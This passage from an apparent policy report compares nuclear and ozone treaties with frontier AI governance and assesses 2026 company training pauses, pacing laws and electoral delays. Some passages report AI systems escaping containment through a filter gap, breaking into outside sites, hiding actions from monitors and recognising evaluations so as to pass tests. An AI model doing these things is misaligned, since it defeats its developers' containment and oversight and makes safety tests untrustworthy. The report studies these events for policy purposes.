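Soviet progress then ended the chance for international control. Until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the United States could offer to give up its monopoly if the Soviet Union agreed not to build a bomb. The test made that offer impossible, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Both countries were also producing plutonium and enriched uranium, which are easy to hide. Every year of production made it harder for a future inspector to prove that a country had handed over all its material, and by the mid-1950s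 both governments accepted that such proof was impossible.

There may never have been enough time for the Baruch Plan. Baruch presented it 38 months before the Soviet test. When countries negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, they took 34 months to get from the first American draft to an agreed text. The treaty took another 20 months to enter into force, even though it demanded much less of the great powers. At the same pace, the Baruch Plan would have taken effect around the start of 1951. In the test T + L < P, L was about four and a half years and P was at most a little over three years, although a Soviet Union that wanted a deal might have paused its project during the talks.

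### What arms control achieved later

The superpowers began to cooperate only after each could destroy the other. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, and ten months later they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this vulnerability also made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible, because by then both sides wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

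The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and the other members. The five keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promise not to build any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

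The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build a bomb, and bombs are expensive. Later agreements between Washington and Moscow limited the largest arsenals, and the end of the Cold War made deep cuts possible. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now.

So control was useful even though it came far too late to prevent an arms race, but the delay was dangerous. If, for illustration, the chance of a nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance over 25 years would be 22 per cent. The fact that no nuclear war happened in those years does not prove that the risk was small.

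### US–Russian limits in 2026

Much of that control has now lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Lewis and Stein (2026) explain in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that it expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. They mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor.

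Russia and the United States did not agree on a successor in those six months. Kommersant's article *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, while Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China. According to the Russian newspaper's source, there was no dialogue by August. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

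On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) quotes an analyst who noted that China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations. A government that takes office in December 2031 may therefore have to negotiate limits from scratch.

An earlier change of president shows that extending an agreement is much easier than replacing one. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, when New START had 16 days left, and extended it for five years on 3 February. He could do so in two weeks because the treaty provided for one extension, which did not need another Senate vote.

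### From a theory about spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, gave the first warning about the ozone layer in June 1974. Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because these chemicals hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland realised that for the same reason CFCs would survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on and can then break down another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer.

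The US government banned most CFC spray cans from October 1978, before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. It relied partly on a chemicals law passed two years earlier. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pump sprays at little cost, and many customers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. The ban did not cover refrigeration, foam or solvents, where CFCs were harder to replace. These uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was close to its earlier peak.

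In May 1985 three British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third each spring. Two months earlier, countries had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Diplomats were already talking to each other, and they adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the report. It required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The protocol came into force on 1 January 1989, three years and seven months after the report of the "ozone hole".

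Negotiators signed the protocol before they had proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and they agreed to halve CFCs rather than phase them out. The strongest evidence came from research flights over Antarctica that were still in progress when they signed. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international AI laboratory, cites the protocol as a precedent but simplifies this history to scientists finding the hole and the world agreeing to phase out CFCs.

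### The adjustment procedure

The Montreal Protocol worked because its members could tighten it. Ordinarily, a change to a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Under the protocol's adjustment procedure, a member proposes a faster cut at least six months before a meeting. If the members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The decision binds every member six months after official notice, without any vote in national parliaments, and a country that objects can escape it only by leaving the protocol.

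At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 for developed countries. This adjustment took effect eight months later, in March 1991. The members also agreed at the meeting to regulate additional chemicals, but this required an amendment, which had to be ratified. Ratification took 25 months, until August 1992. In November 1992, another adjustment brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

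This procedure would be valuable for AI because fixed limits go out of date quickly, as the EU's computing threshold has. It also lets governments start before experts are certain, with a modest limit that they tighten as the evidence improves. But adjustments apply only to substances already on the protocol's list. An AI treaty with the same design could lower a limit on computing power within months, but would need a slow amendment to cover a danger its drafters had not foreseen. Governments would also have to accept future cuts that their legislatures had never approved, which the United States might refuse to do for a technology with military uses.

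### When the ozone layer will recover

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment (cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)).

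The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes its size to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. If ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels, the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger.

A more lasting problem is that the protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that the use would decline and that only 0.5 per cent of the chemicals would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that use instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. They estimate that this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, until about 2073 (Down To Earth, *Repair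 delayed*, 2026). Without the delay, their date would be about 2066, much later than WMO's 2040 for most of the world, so the two estimates probably use different definitions of recovery.

The world could wait fourteen years to respond to ozone depletion because the damage built up slowly and was mostly reversible. Any point of no return was decades away. In 1946, governments had at most three years to agree on nuclear controls, and some AI forecasts imply even less time to act.

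### How frontier AI compares

The table gives a rough comparison. The entries for AI are judgements based on the events described in earlier sections.

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone layer | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivalry | Military, between superpowers | Mostly commercial | Commercial and military |
| Verification | Inspectors and satellites track missiles and nuclear material | Production records and air samples | Possible for chips and data centres, hard for software |
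| Substitutes | None that governments trusted as much | Cheap for sprays, available within years for most other uses | Less capable AI for many tasks, but not for winning the race |
| Cost of restraint | Possible military defeat | Small | Lost income, medicines and military advantage |
| Producers | One country in 1945, nine today | A small number of chemical companies | A handful of leading companies, with others close behind |
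| Visibility of harm | Two destroyed cities | A measurable hole | Break-ins so far, with catastrophe still a forecast |

Rivalry makes AI more like nuclear weapons than like the ozone layer. The United States and China both treat leadership in AI as a matter of security, although Hatz notes that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because it is a general-purpose technology. Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson that a country will not accept a proposal that locks in a rival's lead. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI without first sharing an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

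Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could create such a balance, since each country could attack the other's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence alone. The nuclear precedent is not very reassuring, because the superpowers went through the Cuban missile crisis before they reached a stable balance. The risk of losing control of AI may be a better basis for agreement, because an AI that escaped its Chinese developer would endanger China too, whereas a Soviet bomb was useful to the Soviet Union.

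The largest advantage of the ozone negotiations was the low cost of restraint. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mainly from fewer skin cancers. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of sales at DuPont, the largest producer, which could also expect to sell the replacements. Google and Meta could also absorb some lost AI sales, because they earn most of their revenue from advertising. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so stricter limits would hurt their main business. Climate policy faces a similar difficulty with oil companies. Cutting CFCs also helped even when some countries stayed out, because every tonne avoided did some good. But if one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, an AI agreement has to include every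 developer capable of building one.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) supports a cautious comparison between AI and the ozone agreement. It attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries, but adds that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The financial help continues, and in November 2026 the protocol's members agreed on a fund of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

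The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, is named after President Eisenhower's nuclear programme "Atoms for Peace", but its design is closer to the Montreal Protocol. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of advanced chips to countries that refused to take part. The restriction would work better against a country that had to import its chips than against one that could make its own.

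Verification is harder for AI than for either precedent. CFCs leave evidence in the air, but AI training leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists noticed that one CFC was declining too slowly, and others later traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions then fell. Even so, the protocol's members failed in November 2026 to agree on new monitoring stations. Baker, also in the review, thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues agree that chips are the best thing to control, but point out that chips are not radioactive and that a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied. Chip inspections might therefore detect a large new training run but would do nothing about a dangerous model that someone had already stolen.

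*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) rejects the nuclear model more firmly, arguing that nuclear energy depends on particular materials that only some countries have, whereas AI does not, and that governments don't want anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. The objection about materials is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The political objection is more serious. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and an AI agency that took as long would come too late for a government trying to meet the deadlines in recent forecasts.

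When governments act may depend most on how visible the harm is. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that international rules have rarely come from foresight alone and usually follow a failure, as nuclear safety rules followed the Chernobyl accident. It considers binding limits on many aspects of AI close to impossible until the harm from inaction becomes too great. The ozone agreement is a partial exception, because governments signed it before anyone could count the victims, though only after the ozone hole was found. Visible harm is not always enough either, since the destruction of Hiroshima led to a national law within a year but no international control for decades.

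The ozone hole was a useful warning because it was alarming but still left time to act. An AI takeover would be visible only once it was too late to stop. The break-ins of 2026 were visible earlier and did far less harm than a takeover would. Within months they led to a new clause in a British bill, but they have not yet led to a treaty.

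## Slowing AI development to give governments time

A government that responds slowly could still act in time if the point of no return came later. Slowing AI development could delay that point, because AI improves only as fast as companies train models and run experiments. Two leading companies slowed some of this work in 2026, but by one estimate the longest of these delays postponed dangerous AI by only two or three days. Proposals that could delay it by years would need new laws, and the most ambitious would also need China's agreement.

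### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down first, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The halt covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

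A second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An internal research model found a gap in the filter that kept it offline and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company isolates models during research and monitors them closely once its own staff use them. The company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*,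 2026).

Anthropic said at the time of OpenAI's first pause that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Within a month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make models behave as intended.

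In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

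| Pause | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | 2 weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, announced in late September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Until 1 October, about 6 days after the announcement | Security tests in which AI agents tried to break out |
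| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks, to January | Smaller-scale research |

Even a six-week pause is shorter than the customary gaps between the stages of a British bill, which total ten or eleven weeks. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, but a company decides for itself when to pause and when it has done enough to resume.

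Companies would gain more time if they slowed down together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). But competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back a product, and TechSpot reports that calls for a slowdown have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support. A government could provide this fairly quickly, since letting companies cooperate doesn't require a new regulator.

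### Why a six-week delay may gain only three days

The estimate of two to three days comes from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. It is the median result of the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress, which works roughly as follows:

1. The simulation combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms into one quantity, called effective compute. Each milestone, such as the automated coder, requires a certain amount of it.
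2. Researchers and AI systems run experiments that improve the algorithms. Better algorithms produce better AI, which speeds up the next round of research.
3. Delaying pretraining holds back the next model, but the researchers keep working with the models they already have. The company therefore loses only the extra help that the new model would have given them.
4. The inputs are uncertain, so the forecasters try many combinations and take the median delay.

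Going without a new model for six weeks can delay a company's research by much less than six weeks. If the new model would make research 6 per cent faster than the current one does, the company loses 6 per cent of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. The 6 per cent is only an illustration, but the delay would come close to six weeks only if research stopped altogether.

Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. The figure also leaves out Anthropic's other measures. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company more than the pause does. The pause can also be worthwhile without gaining much time if it stops someone from stealing the weights.

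### A waiting period for new models

A rule that slows research itself should gain more time. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and letting an agency lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland used a simulation to estimate the effect on two milestones, assuming the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same simulation to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

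| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that beats top experts at nearly all tasks | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Later milestones slip by more than the length of the wait because each generation of AI helps build the next, so the delays add up. The effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he considers useful. The two sets of estimates agree, but both rely on the same simulation and could repeat its mistakes.

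A Swift Centre panel of forecasters gave a 19 per cent chance that deliberate slowing, whether voluntary or compulsory, would delay the arrival of AI that beats top experts by at least a year, according to Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. Combining their forecast with the AI Futures Project's dates makes the median arrival date seven to nine months later. This assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether such AI would otherwise arrive soon or late. The assumption could be wrong in either direction, because a shorter timeline leaves less time to organise a slowdown but gives people a stronger reason to want one.

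### Limits on computing power

Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for research. Companies could still use the rest of their chips to serve customers, which would preserve their income and the public benefits of existing models. Computing power used for research is also easier to measure than whether a model is safe enough, which Amodei's preferred rules would require someone to judge.

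California may be the first to try slowing AI development. SB 27, a bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier research and impose a waiting period on new models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. They advised one of the bill's sponsors and hope it passes. The limits would begin on 1 April 2027, less than four months after the bill's introduction, whereas the governor signed California's SB 53 about eight months after it was introduced.

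OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. He acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could cheat. For example, a model trained never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable.

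All these limits would have to be passed by the same governments they are meant to give more time. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals for American law objected that it would take four to six years to pass a statute, fund an agency and write enforceable regulations. That estimate is too pessimistic for a law that sets the limits itself and assigns the work to an existing body, and Biden's reporting requirement took only three months. But if the objection is even partly right, a law to slow AI would come after the developments it was meant to slow, unless legislators started before most voters saw the need.

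### Plan A, Plan S and a legal ban

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal, Plan A, would delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). It assumes that people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can slow development until the world is ready. The United States and China would have to accept limits together, because neither would hold back for that long if the other didn't. Of the delays discussed so far, only this one would clearly give a government formed in December 2031 time to pass an ordinary law.

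Plan S would stop progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue. It is a draft international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. It would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect. The research ban would keep better algorithms from weakening the limits, but it is the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can do some of that research on ordinary computers.

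If China refused either agreement and seemed determined to race, Lifland would fall back on Plan B. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants countries to prohibit superintelligence by law. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he co-wrote, proposes a 20-year ban, first through national laws and then through a treaty. It would also prohibit some kinds of AI that could lead to superintelligence, such as systems that improve other AI systems without limit or that can break out of the computers they run on. This makes the ban easier to enforce than one on superintelligence alone, because inspectors can look for these systems before a superintelligence exists. Developers would have to change course immediately, though, since their models broke out of test environments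 several times in 2026. Senator Sanders's bill would make the American part of such a ban permanent.

The four approaches differ most in what has to happen first:

| Approach | What it limits | Who has to agree | Possible delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company pauses | Particular training runs | One company | Days to weeks |
| Waiting period or research cap | Use of AI and chips for research | A national or state legislature | Months, perhaps more with a tight cap |
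| Plan A or Plan S | Development in all leading countries | The United States and China | Years |
| Legal ban | Superintelligence and the steps towards it | National legislatures, then other countries | Decades, if every country with frontier developers joins |

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have no agreement to slow AI development. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this did not limit AI development. The dialogue that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised in Shenzhen in November 2026 concerns nuclear risks.

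Some people in the industry want talks. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) reports that the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but no chief executives. This technical work could begin before the two governments trust each other.

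Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much depends on China. Amodei expects most of the slowing to come from each side acting alone, while the United States prevents theft and blocks shipments of chips and other materials to China. In a passage quoted in *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026), he sees "a strong chance" that this gains at least a year or two. Lifland thinks researchers will need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, much longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

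Lifland is right that a long slowdown needs China's participation. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a pause that relied on this lead would last a year at most. That is also little time to negotiate a treaty, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol each took more than two years to agree. A temporary pause by both countries, followed by a full agreement, therefore seems more realistic than starting with a finished treaty. They could announce the pause through Britain's proposed G20 compact, but not until November 2027.

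### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection is that less careful rivals would catch up. A company that pauses alone falls behind others in its own country within months, and all of them could then fall behind China. A national law deals with the domestic competition. To address competition with China, Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This reply works for a delay of months, but a delay of years would require a rival country to slow down too, willingly or not.

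Open-weight models are harder to deal with because anyone who has downloaded one can keep improving it during a pause. An agreement that limited large training runs would stop companies from releasing much stronger ones, so it would limit how bad the problem could get. But the dangers of models already available would remain, and would grow as people found better ways to use them.

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ended. If companies stopped training for two years but their computing power kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the first model trained after the pause could use 16 to 25 times as much computing power as the last one trained before it. Researchers would have little experience of the stages in between. Governments could avoid this by gradually raising the limit on computing power used for training, and companies would probably buy fewer chips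 if they couldn't use them. The danger is greatest when a pause has a fixed end date and no plan for what follows.

Delay would also lead to more deaths, because people would wait longer for medical advances. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is very optimistic, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 per cent of people now alive. On this crude count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Christiano's estimate of the takeover risk over the next year is about 25 times as large, though a takeover need not kill everyone and a year's delay would remove only part of the risk. Under a cap on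 research, hospitals and laboratories could also keep using the models they have.

Verification may be the most difficult problem. *AI breakout time* borrows an idea from nuclear inspections, where breakout time is how long a country that cheats would need to build a bomb. An agreement on AI works only if inspectors can detect cheating, and governments can respond, before the cheater reaches dangerous capabilities. Each new model speeds up research on the next, so progress gets faster as those capabilities get closer. Suppose it takes a year to get from 60 to 80 per cent of the way there and six months to cover the rest. A pause at 60 per cent would leave 18 months to detect cheating and respond, but a pause at 80 per cent would leave only six. This is a strong reason to pause early, even though the danger is easier to prove later.

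Amodei proposes checking companies by giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this access, which should make training runs harder to hide. Checking what the models themselves do is less reliable. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not confirmed this.

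Iyer fears that a slowdown would appear to succeed, then fail years later. Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of doing so in 9.6 per cent of cases in one evaluation, compared with 2.8 per cent for an earlier model. Researchers could therefore spend the extra time producing models that behave well only in tests. If Iyer is right, a pause of a year or two would be too short, and governments would need a better standard than good test results for deciding when to end it.

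### Laws that speed development up

The prospect of a limit can make people hurry. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests from 31 October, and the United States carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before that date. An AI company could likewise rush to finish a training run before a cap took effect, or before a stricter president took office in January 2029.

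There is little evidence that AI developers have rushed to release models ahead of regulation. The EU's AI Act gave them a good reason to, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 got two extra years to comply. Yet OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the deadline. One release proves little, but a company trying to beat the deadline would presumably have released its model a few days earlier. A rush would be hard to detect in any case, since AI companies are already racing one another.

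Elections can also speed up development by removing restrictions, as Trump's victory in 2024 did with Biden's executive order on AI. The effect was probably small, because the order required companies to report on their training and did not limit it. Elections have slowed development too, and the local votes against data centres in November 2026 may have a larger effect than the order did. To prevent companies from rushing to train models before a limit takes effect, a legislature can apply the limit from the day it introduces the bill, as governments sometimes do with taxes, or make it cover models that companies have already trained.

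## Do elections make governments slow? The cases compared

Elected governments have taken from a few days to 25 years to respond to the warnings described so far, and elections alone can't explain so wide a range. The table lists the cases from fastest to slowest and adds China for comparison. For most of the AI cases, the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Starting from May 2023, by which time OpenAI's chief executive was warning of human extinction, would shorten those response times by about six months.

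| Case | Warning | First binding rule | Enforceable from | Time from warning | What triggered action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | at once | days | Security fears about a new model |
| UK Covid-19 lockdown | December 2019 | March 2020 | at once | 3 months | Rapidly rising infections |
| China's generative AI rules | November 2022 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 8.5 months | ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals |
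| US reporting order for frontier models | November 2022 | October 2023 | January 2024 | 14 months | ChatGPT and developers' warnings |
| US Atomic Energy Act | June 1945 | August 1946 | January 1947 | 19 months | Hiroshima |
| California's SB 53 | November 2022 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 37 months | Lack of a federal law |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | November 2022 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 44 months | ChatGPT, with a bill already under way |
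| UK frontier AI law | November 2022 | none yet | none yet | over 48 months | Break-ins led to a draft clause |
| US ban on CFC sprays | June 1974 | 1978 | October 1978 | 52 months | A scientific theory |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14.5 years | The ozone hole |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | June 1945 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 25 years | The Cuban missile crisis |

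The fastest case began within days of Fable 5's launch. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and the company disabled both worldwide in response (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The order was an export-control directive, and Anthropic disputed the security concerns behind it (Montti, 2026, *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*). Officials gave Anthropic about 90 minutes' notice. They backed down less than three weeks later, and access resumed on 1 July (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

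In all four of the fastest cases, an earlier law let officials act without a vote in the legislature. Three of the four governments were elected. The longest delays came from negotiations between countries, which a dictator would also have had to conduct. The clearest harm from an election was to the US reporting order. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which undid an existing rule rather than delaying a new one.

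### Why elections might cause delay

One argument against elections is that they discourage spending on prevention. A politician has to raise the money now, but the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. If the chance of a disaster is, for example, 2 per cent a year, the chance of one during a four-year term is just under 8 per cent. In the other 92 per cent of terms, voters have paid for protection they turned out not to need, and a rival can promise to spend the money on something they will notice. Elections also interrupt work in progress, because unfinished bills lapse and new ministers have different priorities.

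*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the best-known evidence. It combines results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with county records of disaster damage and federal spending, to test whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more money. It adjusts for national swings and compares each county with itself over time, so a county that always votes Republican doesn't distort the result.

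Voters rewarded relief after a disaster. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. Government spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

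This was a poor use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent more on preparedness over two election cycles, or $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next cycle. That is $7.37 for every dollar spent. Defences keep working after that, so Healy and Malhotra added the damage prevented in later cycles, reduced to account for interest and wear, and reached a total of about $15 for every dollar. This is an average for past projects, and the next project might return less.

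Despite its title, "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" by Healy and Malhotra found little sign that short-sightedness was why voters failed to reward spending on preparedness. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. Nor did they reward relief spending on shared goods, such as clearing debris. They rewarded only direct payments to people like themselves. A longer term of office would not solve that problem, and AI safety is also a shared good that involves no direct payments to voters.

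Preparedness spending was also tiny. Excluding grants to fire departments, it never exceeded $1.59 per person in the three years before an election, so many voters may not have known about it. A later study fits this explanation. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that people opposed the spending because they lacked information about the advantages of preparedness, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters. If so, politicians could win some support for prevention by explaining what it saves.

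In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire cites polling in which 46 per cent of American voters had negative feelings about AI and 26 per cent had positive ones. Yet AI played no part in the 2024 presidential election and did not appear in Gallup's poll of the country's most important issues. McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue in 2028. If he is right, elections could soon push governments to act on AI, though perhaps on its effects on jobs before its catastrophic risks.

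### When elected governments do plan ahead

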